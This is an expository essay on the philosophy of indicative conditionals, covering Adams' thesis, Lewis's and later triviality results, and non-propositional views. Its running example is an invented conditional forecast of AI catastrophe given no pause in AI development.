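# The Probability of "If": Adams' Thesis, the Triviality Theorems and Conditional Forecasts of AI Catastrophe

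## What "C is likely if A" could mean

"Doom is 50 percent likely if there is no pause" is a conditional forecast. "Doom" here means a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction caused by artificial intelligence, and a "pause" is a halt to the training of more powerful AI systems. The forecaster may give doom a lower probability overall, because they may think a pause quite possible and doom much less likely if one happens. Perhaps "if there is no pause, there will be doom" is a single claim, true or false in the way that "it will rain tomorrow" is, and the forecaster thinks it is 50 percent likely to be true. Or perhaps there is no such claim, and 50 percent is the probability the forecaster gives to doom when supposing that there is no pause.

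Philosophers have mostly studied this question using examples about dice, elections and late planes. They usually start from Adams' thesis, named after Ernest Adams of Berkeley, which is the claim that the probability of "if A, then C" is the conditional probability of C given A. David Lewis proved in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976) that, on standard assumptions, no single proposition can have that probability for every rational thinker, even though the thesis seems obvious.

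### Worlds and weights

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if A, C", written A→C, where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. The forecast contains an indicative conditional, one about what is or will be the case, as opposed to a counterfactual such as "if they hadn't paused, there would have been doom". Someone can accept the indicative "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and reject the counterfactual "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", a pair of examples that goes back to Adams. The classification of forecasts is disputed, because some philosophers group conditionals about the future with the counterfactuals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), Dorothy Edgington notes the dispute and takes the traditional view that plain statements about the past, present or future with an if-clause attached are all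 of one kind.

A proposition is true or false at each possible world, so we can treat it as the set of worlds where it is true. Ciardelli and Ommundsen note in *Probabilities of conditionals* that a world only has to specify whatever matters to the problem at hand, so six worlds are enough for one roll of a die. A person's credence in a proposition is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. We can model her credences by giving each world a weight, with the weights summing to 1. Her credence in a proposition is then the total weight of the worlds in it.

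Four kinds of world are enough for the forecast. The distribution below is invented, and no one's real estimates lie behind it.

| | Doom | No doom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Pause | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The conditional probability of C given A is the share of A's weight that falls on worlds where C is also true:

P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided P(A) is above 0.

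The conditional probability of doom given no pause is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, so this forecaster's credences match her forecast. The conditional probability of doom given a pause is 0.02/0.20 = 0.10.

Conditionalisation is the rule that when a person learns B with certainty, her new probability for C should be her old P(C|B). If she learns that there will be no pause, she strikes out the "Pause" row of the table and rescales the remaining entries so that they sum to 1. The two entries of 0.40 become 0.50 each.

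### Looking for the proposition

If the forecaster is reporting her credence in some proposition, that proposition should have a probability of 0.50 in the table. But the obvious candidates, doom and the conjunction "there is no pause and there is doom", have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.40.

Another candidate is the material conditional, A⊃C, which is false only when A is true and C is false. Logic textbooks have used it for "if" since Gottlob Frege introduced it into modern logic in 1879. "No pause ⊃ doom" is false only in the worlds with no pause and no doom, which have a total probability of 0.40, so the conditional's probability is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

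Ten points may not look like much of a miss. But the gap between the two quantities is

P(A⊃C) − P(C|A) = P(not A) × P(not C|A),

which is 0.20 × 0.50 in this case and can get far larger when the antecedent is improbable. Take "if there is a pause, there will be doom". The forecaster's conditional probability is 0.10. The material conditional gets 0.82, since all the worlds without a pause count in its favour. Edgington makes the point with a job candidate called Sue. A speaker is 90 percent certain that Sue won't get an offer, and thinks it only 10 percent likely that she will decline if she does get one. The material conditional "offer ⊃ decline" comes out 91 percent probable.

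A fair die shows the same thing with probabilities that nobody disputes. For "if it lands even, it lands two", the conditional probability is 1/3, because one of the three even faces is a two. The material conditional is false only at four and six, so its probability is 2/3. That seems too high for a sentence that two of the three even faces would refute.

### Supposing

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote in 1929 that two people who argue over "if p, will q?" while in doubt about p are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. They are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. Philosophers now call this procedure the Ramsey test. To judge "if A, C", a person supposes A, keeps as much as possible of what they otherwise believe, and considers how likely C then seems. When supposing A works like conditionalising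 on A, the result is P(C|A). The forecaster ignores the "Pause" row and calculates doom's share of the remaining probability, which is 0.50.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* reprints the longer passage, in which Ramsey says that if p turns out false, the degrees of belief are "rendered void". On that view, a pause would not show that the forecaster who said 50 percent was right or wrong. Ramsey also thought that for someone already certain that p is false, the question means nothing except as one about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. His test gives a way to arrive at a number, but it doesn't settle whether the person using it is assessing a proposition.

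### Adams on conditional bets

Adams came to the equation from logic. Adams (1965) opened *The Logic of Conditionals* with nine inferences that are valid if "if" is the material conditional but that he expected readers to reject or at least doubt. One starts from the premise that John will come on the 10 o'clock plane and concludes that, if he doesn't, he will come on the 11 o'clock. Suppose, Adams wrote, that John has sent a telegram saying he will be on the 10 o'clock plane and, failing that, on the 2 o'clock. Anyone who has read it has reason to assert the premise and deny the conclusion.

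Adams thought that "true" had no clear ordinary sense for conditionals, least of all for those with false antecedents, so he did not put this by saying that the premise could be true and the conclusion false. He asked instead when a person is justified in asserting a conditional, and he answered by considering bets. A bet on "if A, C" is normally conditional, in force only if A turns out true. It then wins if C is true and loses if C is false.

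Adams counts such a bet as justified if it is much more likely to win than to lose, however likely it is to be called off. Requiring that the bet will probably win would be too strict, because it wins only if A and C are both true, so no conditional with an unlikely antecedent would pass. Requiring only that it will probably not lose would be too lax. Adams's example was the claim that if China got to the moon before anyone else, it would grow rice there. A bet on that claim would probably not have lost, but it was even less likely to win than to lose.

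In the invented forecast, each of the three standards corresponds to one of the candidates. A bet on "if there is no pause, doom" has a 0.40 chance of winning, which is the probability of the conjunction, and a 0.60 chance of not losing, which is the probability of the material conditional. Adams's standard compares only the probabilities of doom and no doom in the "No pause" row, and the ratio between them determines P(C|A).

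In the formal part of the paper, Adams defined the probability of a conditional as P(A and C)/P(A) when P(A) is not zero. When P(A) is zero, he set it to 1, which he admitted was arbitrary. He was blunter ten years later in his 1975 book, whose fundamental assumption, as quoted by Ciardelli and Ommundsen, was that "the probability of an indicative conditional is a conditional probability".

### Stalnaker's addition

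Robert Stalnaker also used bets. In *Probability and Conditionals* (1970), he showed that a conditional bet always has the same outcome as a suitable pair of ordinary bets, which is why the ratio gives its fair price. For example, someone who wants to stake $6 on the die landing two, on condition that it lands even, can instead bet $3 on odd and $3 on two. At fair odds, the first bet returns $6 if it wins and the second returns $18. If the die lands odd, she gets her $6 back, just as if the conditional bet were called off. If it lands on four or six, she loses $6, and if it lands on two, she gains $12. Risking $6 to gain $12 is fair when the probability of winning is 1/3.

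Stalnaker then took the step Adams had avoided and introduced conditional *propositions*, which have truth values at worlds like any other propositions. He required the probability of each one to equal the conditional probability of its consequent on its antecedent. For example, the proposition "if Nixon is nominated then Johnson will win" should be exactly as probable as a Johnson win on the condition that Nixon is nominated. Stalnaker thus treated the number as the probability that something is true, whereas Adams in 1965 had treated it as a measure of how well justified an assertion is.

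His equation also reached further. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024), in *Probability for Trivalent Conditionals*, separate two theses by their scope:

- Adams' thesis: P(A→C) = P(C|A) when A and C contain no conditionals.
- Stalnaker's thesis: P(A→C) = P(C|A) for all A and C, including those that contain conditionals.

Adams' thesis and Stalnaker's thesis both cover "if there is no pause, there will be doom". Only Stalnaker's covers "if there is no pause, then if safety research stalls, there will be doom", whose consequent is itself a conditional. Adams had grounds for leaving out sentences that have conditionals as parts. He found it hard to see what anyone could mean by saying that either John will graduate if he passes history or he won't graduate if he doesn't. The people he asked mostly took it as a remark about which conditionals one could justifiably assert.

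The literature does not use these names consistently. Ciardelli and Ommundsen credit the equation to Adams in general, and note that many others call it Stalnaker's, although Stalnaker held it only briefly. Other authors state Adams' thesis as a claim about assertability, meaning how fit a conditional is to be asserted. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) took the thesis to be that the assertability of an indicative conditional goes by P(C|A), much as that of other sentences goes by their probability of being true.

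The distinction matters because one can accept the claim about assertability and deny the equation about probability, as Lewis did in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*. He kept the truth conditions of A⊃C for the indicative conditional but measured its assertability by P(C|A). On his account, the forecaster is 60 percent confident that her conditional is true, while its assertability for her is 0.50. Adams's early work concerns assertability, but Ciardelli and Ommundsen stress that he later consistently and deliberately wrote about probability.

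### From credences to truth conditions

Hájek (2014) observed that for most of language, truth comes first and probability second. A speaker knows what would make "it will rain" true and then asks how likely that is. Much of the work on conditionals starts with probability instead, and Stalnaker gave a reason for this. Philosophers agreed on little about the logic of conditionals and had only vague intuitions to argue from. The meaning of "probability" was controversial too, but its mathematics was well established. He therefore proposed using probability to "discover and justify" the rules for when conditionals are true.

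We can see the equation's appeal by using it as a constraint on where the conditional is true. All sides agree that "If there is no pause, there will be doom" is false at worlds with no pause and no doom. Suppose, as most accounts also say, that it is true at worlds with no pause and doom. Those worlds contribute 0.40 to its probability. The equation requires 0.50, so the other 0.10 must come from worlds with a pause. Those worlds have a total probability of 0.20, so the conditional must be true at half of them by weight. In general, A→C must be true in the same proportion of the not-A worlds as C is in the A worlds. With the die, "if it lands even, it lands two" must be true at two, false at four and six, and true at exactly one of the three odd faces, though the equation doesn't determine which one.

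A theory of truth conditions would have to fill that gap, and Stalnaker already had one. On his theory, a conditional is true if its consequent is true at the most similar world where its antecedent is true. He had developed the theory on separate grounds, but its logic turned out to be the one conditionals must have to satisfy his probability requirement. It was reasonable to take the match as a sign that he had found what conditionals mean.

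Lewis agreed that this would have been the nicest explanation of how people use conditionals. If truth conditions guaranteed the equation, "if" would need no special rule of assertion, since people would assert a conditional to the extent that they thought it probably true, as they do with other sentences. But the explanation works only if a conditional expresses the same proposition for everyone. The pause worlds where the conditional is true must have a total probability of 0.10 for this forecaster. Those same worlds must also have the probability the equation requires for a colleague who distributes her credence over them quite differently, and for each forecaster after she learns something new.

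## Lewis's proof and the later triviality theorems

"If there is no pause, there will be doom" has a probability of 0.50 only if it is true in half of the forecaster's pause worlds, weighted by probability. Lewis's first proof shows that this can't still hold once she learns whether there will be doom.

Suppose she learns that there will be doom. She strikes out the "No doom" column of her table, leaving only doom worlds, with or without a pause. Her conditional probability of doom given no pause is now 1, so by Adams' thesis her credence in the conditional is 1 too. Conditionalising only removes worlds and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the conditional must already have been true at all the doom worlds, including those with a pause, which had a total probability of 0.02. If she learns instead that there will be no doom, her conditional probability drops to 0. By the same reasoning,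 the conditional was already false at every world without doom, including those with a pause, which had a total probability of 0.18.

So the conditional is true at exactly the doom worlds, and its probability is 0.42, but the thesis requires 0.50. The pause worlds can contribute only 0.02 of the 0.10 needed from them.

### The proof line by line

For the general proof, let A and C be any sentences for which P(A and C) and P(A and not C) are both above 0.

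1. P(A→C) = P(A→C|C) × P(C) + P(A→C|not C) × P(not C)
2. P(A→C|C) = P(C|A and C) = 1
3. P(A→C|not C) = P(C|A and not C) = 0
4. P(A→C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C)
5. P(C|A) = P(C)

Line 1 is the law of total probability, which splits the probability of any proposition into the part where C is true and the part where C is false. Line 2 applies the thesis to a person who has conditionalised on C. Her credence in the conditional, P(A→C|C), must equal her conditional probability of C given A, P(C|A and C), which is 1. Line 3 does the same for a person who has conditionalised on not C. Line 4 substitutes these values into line 1, and line 5 applies the thesis to the original credences.

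According to line 5, A makes no difference to the probability of C. Lewis's counterexample was a person about to throw a fair die, who gives a six a probability of 1/6, but 1/3 given an even number. Boylan and Mandelkern, in *Probability and triviality*, use the sentence "If the car crashes, the airbag will go off". By line 4, that sentence would be no more probable than "The airbag will go off".

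Line 5 is absurd but not a contradiction, because a very weak language might offer no counterexample. Suppose a language has three possible sentences C, D and E, no two of which can be true together. Let A be "C or D". Then P(C|A) is P(C)/(P(C) + P(D)), which is larger than P(C) for anyone who gives all three some probability. Lewis concluded that the thesis can hold for every probability function only in a language without three such sentences. He called such a language trivial, and philosophers have called proofs of this kind triviality results ever since.

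### What the proof assumes

The five lines depend on four assumptions.

1. Every rational person's credences satisfy Adams' thesis.
2. "If A, C" expresses one fixed proposition, the same for every thinker and the same before and after she learns something.
3. Rational credences are closed under conditionalisation: if a person's credences are rational, so are the ones she gets by conditionalising on C or on not C.
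4. Credences in conditionals obey the ordinary laws of probability, including the law of total probability.

The first three assumptions give an equation that does most of the work:

P(A→C|B) = P(C|A and B), provided P(A and B) is above 0.

To derive the update equation, suppose a person conditionalises on B. By the third assumption her new credences are rational, so by the first they satisfy the thesis. By the second, the conditional still expresses the same proposition after she updates. Line 2 takes B to be C, and line 3 takes B to be not-C. Anyone who accepts the update equation, for whatever reason, can complete the proof with the law of total probability.

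Lewis acknowledged the second assumption in 1986, writing that his arguments don't apply if the interpretation of "if" varies with the credences of the person using it. He counted this proposal as a rival explanation of why people assert conditionals as they do.

The fourth assumption is hard to avoid because the proof works even if conditionals are neither true nor false. Lewis pointed out in 1976 that the proof uses only the laws of probability, which can be restated in terms of what is deducible from what, without mentioning truth. A defender of the thesis would therefore have to change those laws. She could refuse to join conditionals to other sentences with "and", so that "A→C and C" has no probability and line 1 makes no sense. Or she could stop adding up probabilities where conditionals are involved. Lewis didn't see what anyone would gain by still calling the results probabilities.

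### What a person can learn

Lewis's first result concerns a conditional that satisfies the thesis for every probability function. A theory of "if" does not need the thesis to hold that widely, since some probability functions may not represent beliefs that anyone could have. His second result therefore covers any class of probability functions closed under conditionalisation, and the same reasoning proves it.

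Lewis came to think that this still assumed too much. The proof uses two pieces of evidence, C and not C. A person's total evidence is usually specific, and the negation of something specific is unspecific. A student may find out that she failed an exam, but if she didn't fail, she finds out her grade.

His third result allows for this. It requires closure only under a finite list of possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which is true. Suppose the student can learn whether she got a distinction, a pass or a fail, and a strict examiner might have given any of the three. Her probability of a fail is 0.30, but it is 0.50 given that the strict examiner marked the paper. The thesis therefore requires a probability of 0.50 for "if the strict examiner marked it, I failed". If she learns that she failed, the thesis raises that probability to 1. If she learns that she got a pass, or that she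 got a distinction, the thesis lowers it to 0. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.30 for the conditional, which contradicts the required 0.50. The argument doesn't need her to be able to learn only that she didn't fail.

The other worry was that conditionalising on evidence makes a person certain of it. She gives probability 0 to the possibility that she has mistaken the evidence, and no later conditionalising can raise that probability. Lewis thought an ideally rational agent would conditionalise, because such an agent never mistakes the evidence. He granted that this would be unreasonable for the rest of us, and turned to Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Under that rule, experience raises the probability of C to some value below 1, and the person's credences conditional on C and conditional on not C do not change.

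The thesis fails here because, under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of any fixed proposition changes linearly with P(C), and conditional probabilities mostly don't. Each extra ten points for C changes the proposition's probability by the same amount. But if the forecaster's credence in doom rises from 0.42 to 0.52 and then to 0.62, her conditional probability of doom given no pause rises from 0.500 to 0.599 and then to 0.693. The first step adds 9.9 points and the second adds 9.3, so no fixed proposition can match both. Lewis's fourth result is that the thesis fails in this way whenever A is possible both with and without C but not equally probable in the two cases.

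The philosopher Wayne Davis suggested to Lewis that we should instead give up closure, because the thesis is compelling and closure rules it out. Lewis replied that closure rules out only one explanation of our habits of assertion, and that there were others. This reply is less persuasive to someone who finds the equation about probability compelling in itself.

### Proofs from one piece of evidence

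Alan Hájek and Ned Hall found a proof in 1994 that needs only one update, and Boylan and Mandelkern set it out. Applied to the forecast, the proof uses the sentence "if there is a pause or there is doom, there is a pause". The probability of a pause or doom is 0.60 and the probability of a pause is 0.20, so the conditional probability is 1/3. If the forecaster then learns that there will be no pause, the antecedent is still possible, because there may be doom, but the consequent is certainly false. Her credence in the conditional must therefore fall to 0. This means the conditional was already false at every world without a pause, so its probability before the update was at most 0.20, which is less than 1/3.

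In general, P(not A|not A or B) equals P(not A)/P(not A or B). This is larger than P(not A) whenever "not A" is possible and "not A or B" is less than certain. But after an update on A, the conditional can be true only where A is false, so its probability is at most P(not A). The evidence in this proof is ordinary, since the forecaster could learn from the news that there will be no pause.

Stalnaker noticed a more basic problem in 1974, in a letter to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. On most accounts, a conditional with a true antecedent is true exactly when its consequent is. Given that, the thesis amounts to

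P(A→C) = P(A→C|A).

Under the thesis, a conditional must be probabilistically independent of its antecedent, so a person who learns that A is true must be exactly as confident of A→C as before. Boylan and Mandelkern credit Stalnaker with observing that, once we see this, it is unclear why we should expect or want the thesis to hold in general.

Independence is also easy to upset. Suppose the forecaster's conditional does have the right probability, and is true in pause worlds that make up 0.10 of the 0.20 she gives to a pause. She then rules out the other 0.10. The proportions in the "No pause" row don't change, so the conditional probability of doom is still 0.50. But the conditional is now true in 0.50 of the remaining 0.90, which gives it a probability of about 0.56. A defender can object that nobody ever learns exactly this, since the evidence is partly about the conditional itself. Hájek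 gave a similar argument from updating and concluded that the thesis is "easily torn asunder". *A misleading triviality argument* quotes this remark while replying to him.

Richard Bradley's 2000 argument uses almost no numbers. If a person gives C probability 0 and A a positive probability, the thesis implies that she gives A→C probability 0. This principle, known as preservation, is plausible even without the thesis. For example, someone who is certain there will be no doom, and thinks there may be no pause, can't also think it somewhat likely that there will be doom if there is no pause.

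Now suppose A→C is true at some worlds where C is false, and A is true at some worlds where C is false. A person could be sure that the actual world is in one of these two groups and give some credence to each. She would then give C probability 0 but give both A and A→C positive probability, which violates preservation. So if preservation holds for everyone, either A entails C or A→C does. The forecaster's conditional needs a probability of 0.10 from the pause worlds, and only 0.02 of that can come from worlds with doom. It must therefore be true at some pause worlds without doom, so her case violates preservation.

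Bradley's argument assumes that a reasonable person could be certain of any consistent proposition. It doesn't require her to have become certain by conditionalising, and Boylan and Mandelkern remark that giving up closure doesn't obviously help against it.

### One person who learns nothing

In 1989 Hájek published a counting argument that does not involve updating on evidence. If there are three worlds, each with a probability of 1/3, then the conditional probability of the first world, given that the actual world is the first or the second, is 1/2. But every proposition is a set of these worlds, so its probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Since no proposition has a probability of 1/2, none can be the conditional.

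The forecaster's table has the same problem. Its four cells give sixteen propositions, with probabilities of 0, 0.02, 0.18, 0.20, 0.40, 0.42, 0.58, 0.60, 0.80, 0.82, 0.98 and 1, and her 0.50 is not among them. Hájek's general result, which he restates in *The Fall of Adams' Thesis*, is that a probability function with finitely many values has more distinct conditional probabilities than distinct probabilities of propositions, except in trivial cases. In *Stalnaker's Hypothesis*, Demir thinks the triviality results can't settle the matter because they usually depend on controversial assumptions such as closure, but he singles out an argument of Hájek's that doesn't appear to depend on them.

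A natural reply is that three worlds are too few. If we split the third world into two halves with probability 1/6 each, a conditional that is true at the first world and at one of the halves has a probability of 1/2. *Revisiting the Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability* (Węgrecki and Wroński, 2022) shows that we can always extend a finite set of worlds to a larger finite one in which the thesis holds for all the original propositions, with conditionals nested to any fixed depth. But the larger set contains new propositions, and Hájek's result applies to it in turn.

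The counting argument therefore refutes Stalnaker's thesis for finite sets of worlds, but it doesn't refute Adams' thesis for a person who starts with a limited number of sentences about dice or pauses. Van Fraassen and Alexander Pruss have constructed richer spaces in which the thesis holds for a single person's credences.

Stalnaker's 1974 letter contained a proof against his own thesis, and it too concerns a single person at a single time. The proof needs an antecedent that contains a conditional. Suppose again that "if there is no pause, there will be doom" is true at pause worlds with a total probability of 0.10. Let D be "either there is no pause, or if there is no pause there will be doom". D is true at those pause worlds and at all the no-pause worlds, which have probability 0.80, so D has probability 0.90. The conditional "if D, then there is no pause and there is doom" then has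 a conditional probability of 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44.

On Stalnaker's theory, if D is true at a world, the nearest D world is that world itself. The new conditional is therefore true at the no-pause worlds with doom, which have probability 0.40, and false at the other D worlds. D is false at the remaining worlds, which have probability 0.10. These are pause worlds where "if there is no pause, there will be doom" is false. For the new conditional to be true at one of them, the nearest D world would have to be a no-pause world with doom. Since D is true at every no-pause world, this would also be the nearest no-pause world, which would make "if there is no pause, there will be doom" true, contradicting the assumption that it is false. So the new conditional is false at all of these worlds, and its probability is 0.40, not 0.44.

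*Sequence and Consequence* (2024) credits Stalnaker with the general theorem that no non-trivial model that ranks worlds in this way satisfies the equation for antecedents of this form. It also proves that other models of conditionals fail for other kinds of nesting, and concludes that everyone must explain away the appeal of the versions of the thesis that their logic rules out. These results don't refute Adams' thesis, which covers only conditionals whose parts contain no further conditionals. But Stalnaker's argument for conditional propositions had relied on the match between his truth conditions and his equation, and the proof shows that the two are incompatible once antecedents can contain conditionals.

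A different route to triviality for one person uses import-export, the principle that "if B, then if A, C" is equivalent to "if A and B, C". By Stalnaker's thesis, the probability of the nested sentence is P(A→C|B). By import-export, this is also the probability of "if A and B, C", which is P(C|A and B). The two together give the update equation, although nobody has updated on anything, and Lewis's proof goes through as before. Khoo and Mandelkern argue that import-export is not valid for indicative conditionals in natural language, which would remove a premise from many triviality results. (Allan Gibbard used import-export in a separate proof that doesn't involve probability.)

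Branden Fitelson's strengthening of Lewis's theorem, published in 2015, also works with the update equation for a single probability function. Let B be the material conditional A⊃C. Where A and A⊃C are both true, C is true, so P(A→C|A⊃C) is 1. Where A⊃C is false, A is true and C is false, so the probability of A→C there is 0. By total probability, P(A→C) equals P(A⊃C). The equation also makes P(A→C) equal P(C|A), so the forecaster's P(C|A) of 0.50 would have to equal both P(A⊃C), which is 0.60, and P(C), which is 0.42. Besides making A irrelevant to C, then, the equation can hold only for someone who is already certain of A, or certain that C is true if A is.

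### "Might" and "probably"

Similar proofs apply to other words that express uncertainty, such as "might". Suppose "there might be doom" stated a fixed proposition, and every rational person gave it probability 1 if she gave doom any probability above 0, and probability 0 otherwise. Someone who learned that there will be no doom would then give the proposition 0, so it must be false at every world without doom. Its probability therefore can't exceed the probability of doom, which is 0.42 for the forecaster, but the supposition requires it to be 1.

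The same result holds for "probably". The forecaster's credence in no doom is 0.58, so she should accept "there will probably be no doom". Suppose that sentence expressed a fixed proposition, and people were certain of it whenever their credence in no doom was above one half. Then her credence in it would have to be 1. But it would be 0 if she learned that there will be doom, so it can't be more than 0.58 now.

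*General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (2016) covers such words, which philosophers call epistemic modals, together with conditionals and claims about what a person values. Its main point is that the popular reply that these sentences have no truth conditions succeeds only if its defenders also give up basic principles about how people revise their beliefs. These include idempotence (learning the same thing twice is no different from learning it once) and commutativity (the order in which a person learns two things doesn't matter).

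### Must the thesis survive every update?

Lewis reasoned that if the thesis were a requirement of rationality, every rational person would satisfy it whatever she had learned. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, objects that this account of rational requirements on credence is implausibly strong, and adds that Lewis later abandoned it in other contexts. Fitelson concludes that the triviality results give no reason to reject Adams' thesis.

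Lewis's principle about objective chance is an example of a weaker requirement. If a person is sure that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, her credence in heads should be 0.50. After she sees it land heads, her credence should be 1, even though she is still sure that the chance before the toss was 50 percent. Lewis didn't regard this as a counterexample, because his principle applies only when a person's other evidence is what he called admissible, and news of the outcome isn't. Someone could restrict Adams' thesis in the same way, so that it doesn't apply to people who have learned C or not C, which would leave lines 2 and 3 without support.

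It is less clear that the restriction is justified. The chance principle has to stop applying when the coin lands, because it would otherwise give the wrong answer. But Adams' thesis seems to give the right answers in Lewis's cases. A person who learns that there will be doom, and doesn't know whether there will be a pause, should be certain that there will be doom if there is no pause. If she learns that there will be no doom, she should reject the conditional. The restriction would exempt people from the thesis in exactly the cases where they seem to obey it. It also doesn't help with the counting argument or Stalnaker's proof, because nobody in them learns anything.

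### Where each response breaks the proof

If the meaning of "if" depends on the evidence, lines 2 and 3 are about different propositions from the one in line 1. Boylan and Mandelkern develop this idea by making the conditional's meaning depend on everything the person using it is certain of. When she learns C, her sentence "if A, C" expresses a new proposition, and the thesis then has to hold only for the new proposition. This blocks Lewis's first proof, but they leave open whether it blocks the others.

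Another response changes how the probabilities in line 1 are calculated. In *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022), a conditional with a false antecedent has a third value, neither true nor false, and a bet on it is called off. But a bet on the conditional *and* some further sentence can still win if the further sentence is true. Under these rules, the conjunction of the forecaster's conditional with doom has a probability of 0.42, and its conjunction with no doom has a probability of 0.18. These sum to 0.60, but the conditional alone has a probability of 0.50, so the law of total probability fails.

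Some people think that "if" only restricts a word such as "probably", and that the if-clause and the main clause don't combine into a proposition that "probably" applies to. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* disputes that this view avoids the triviality problem.

| Response | What it gives up | Effect on the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionals state no proposition (Adams) | Ordinary probabilities for conditionals and their compounds | Line 1 has no "A→C and C" to measure |
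| "If" is the material conditional (Lewis) | Adams' thesis as an equation about probability, though not as a rule of assertion | Line 3 fails, so lines 4 and 5 don't follow |
| What "if" expresses depends on the evidence (Boylan and Mandelkern) | One fixed proposition for all thinkers | Lines 2 and 3 concern new propositions |
| "If" restricts the probability word | A proposition that joins A and C | "Probably" never applies to A→C |
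| Conditionals can have a third value (*Certain and Uncertain Inference*) | The law of total probability | Line 1 fails |
| Nested conditionals don't collapse into simple ones (Khoo and Mandelkern) | Import-export | Blocks the proofs that use import-export, but not Lewis's own or Stalnaker's |
| Rational requirements can lapse (Fitelson) | The thesis as a requirement after every update | Lines 2 and 3 lose their support |

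## The view that conditionals state no proposition

Adams kept the equation but denied that conditionals state propositions. On his view, someone who accepts "if A, C" has a high credence in C on the supposition that A, and does not thereby believe any further claim. The forecaster's 50 percent is her credence in doom on the supposition that there is no pause.

Edgington has defended this view since the 1980s. Gibbard argued for it in 1981 with the story of Sly Pete, in which two men with no false beliefs accept opposed conditionals about the same hand of poker. Jonathan Bennett defended it in *A Philosophical Guide to Conditionals* (2003).

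### Accepting a conditional

*Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?* (Edgington 1986) gives an account of acceptance that is close to the Ramsey test. A person accepts "if A, C" to the extent that she thinks "A and C" is nearly as likely as A. Her confidence in the conditional is measured by the probability of "A and C" divided by that of A, but she doesn't have to calculate it. Someone can be confident that public spending will rise if Labour wins without having thought about Labour's chances. A person deciding what to do often judges what will happen if she does x before she has any idea how likely she is to do x. Likewise, a forecaster can put the probability of doom at 50 percent if there is no pause without having an opinion about how likely a pause is.

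On Edgington's view, a speaker who says "if you press that switch, there will be an explosion" asserts the consequent conditionally. If the hearer presses the switch, her remark has the force of a plain assertion that there will be an explosion. If he doesn't, she has asserted no proposition, but she has still expressed a conditional belief and given him a reason to leave the switch alone.

Conditional questions and commands work in a similar way. Childless people who read "if you have children, how many?" on a form aren't being asked how many children they have in the nearest possible world where they are parents. Someone told to take an umbrella if it rains hasn't disobeyed when the day stays dry, even if he would have left it at home had it rained. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edgington counts this in favour of her view, because "if" can introduce a supposition in all these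 cases without forming a conditional proposition.

Ciardelli and Ommundsen answer Lewis's doubt about calling such numbers probabilities. For them, the number is the probability of an ordinary proposition, the consequent, after a supposition has removed some of the worlds. They also argue that people's judgements about conditionals do break the laws of probability. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die and hidden the result, and call one, two and three "low". "If it landed low, it landed two" seems to have a probability of 1/3. Its probability is 1 given that the die landed even, since two is the only low even number, and 0 given that the die landed odd. Even and odd are equally likely, so by the law of total probability the conditional should have a probability of 1/2. Few people would give up 1/3 for that reason. Ciardelli and Ommundsen conclude that the law holds for propositions and that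 the conditional is not a proposition.

### Edgington's two questions

Edgington has an argument against conditional propositions that doesn't start from Adams' thesis. It uses two questions.

- If you are certain that "A and not C" is false, but not certain that A is false, should you be certain that if A, C?
- If you think A unlikely, can you also think it unlikely that if A, C?

The answer to both questions seems to be yes. On certainty, she imagines an informant who knows whether A and whether C, but feels able to reveal only that "A and not C" is false. That is enough for the hearer to conclude that if A, C. On unlikely antecedents, she imagines an honest respondent in an opinion poll. Nobody would accuse him of contradicting himself if he were 90 percent sure that Labour will lose and also rejected "if Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service".

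No proposition fits both answers. Suppose "if A, C" expresses a proposition X. If A⊃C entails X, then X is true at every world where A is false, so anyone who thinks A unlikely must think X likely, and the poll respondent is inconsistent. If A⊃C doesn't entail X, then X is false at some world where A⊃C is true. Someone could be certain of A⊃C but give that world some credence, and so not be certain of X. The informant's hearer would then not be entitled to her conclusion.

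The forecaster's table shows how large the failure can be. She gives 0.10 to "if there is a pause, there will be doom". If X were true at every world without a pause, its probability would be at least 0.80, so X must be false at some of those worlds. The pause worlds with doom have a probability of 0.02. If X is true at those worlds, it needs another 0.08 from the no-pause worlds to reach 0.10, and it must be false at the remaining no-pause worlds, which have a probability of 0.72.

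Now suppose an informant tells her only that there won't be a pause without doom. She rules out "pause and no doom", which had probability 0.18, leaving a total of 0.82. Doom occurs in all the remaining pause worlds, so she should be certain that if there is a pause, there will be doom, and her conditional probability does rise from 0.10 to 1. But the probability of X rises only to 0.10/0.82, or about 0.12, because X is still false at the no-pause worlds that had probability 0.72.

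This argument relies on weaker assumptions than Lewis's. It requires people's confidence in the conditional to be complete in the informant case and low in the poll case, but not to equal P(C|A) exactly. It also requires "if A, C" to express the same proposition in both cases, which Stalnaker denies. Defenders of the material conditional instead deny that the poll respondent is consistent.

In 1986 Edgington made the argument row by row, using the truth table. If the truth values of A and C don't always determine the truth value of the conditional, then at least one row must leave it open. For each row, she described someone who can plainly be sure of a conditional but would have to be unsure of it if that row left its truth value open. In her example for the row where both parts are false, a woman knows that John and Mary spent yesterday evening together, but not whether they went to the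 party. She can be sure that if John went, Mary did. If the conditional could be either true or false when neither of them went, she would also have to ask whether Mary would have gone if John had.

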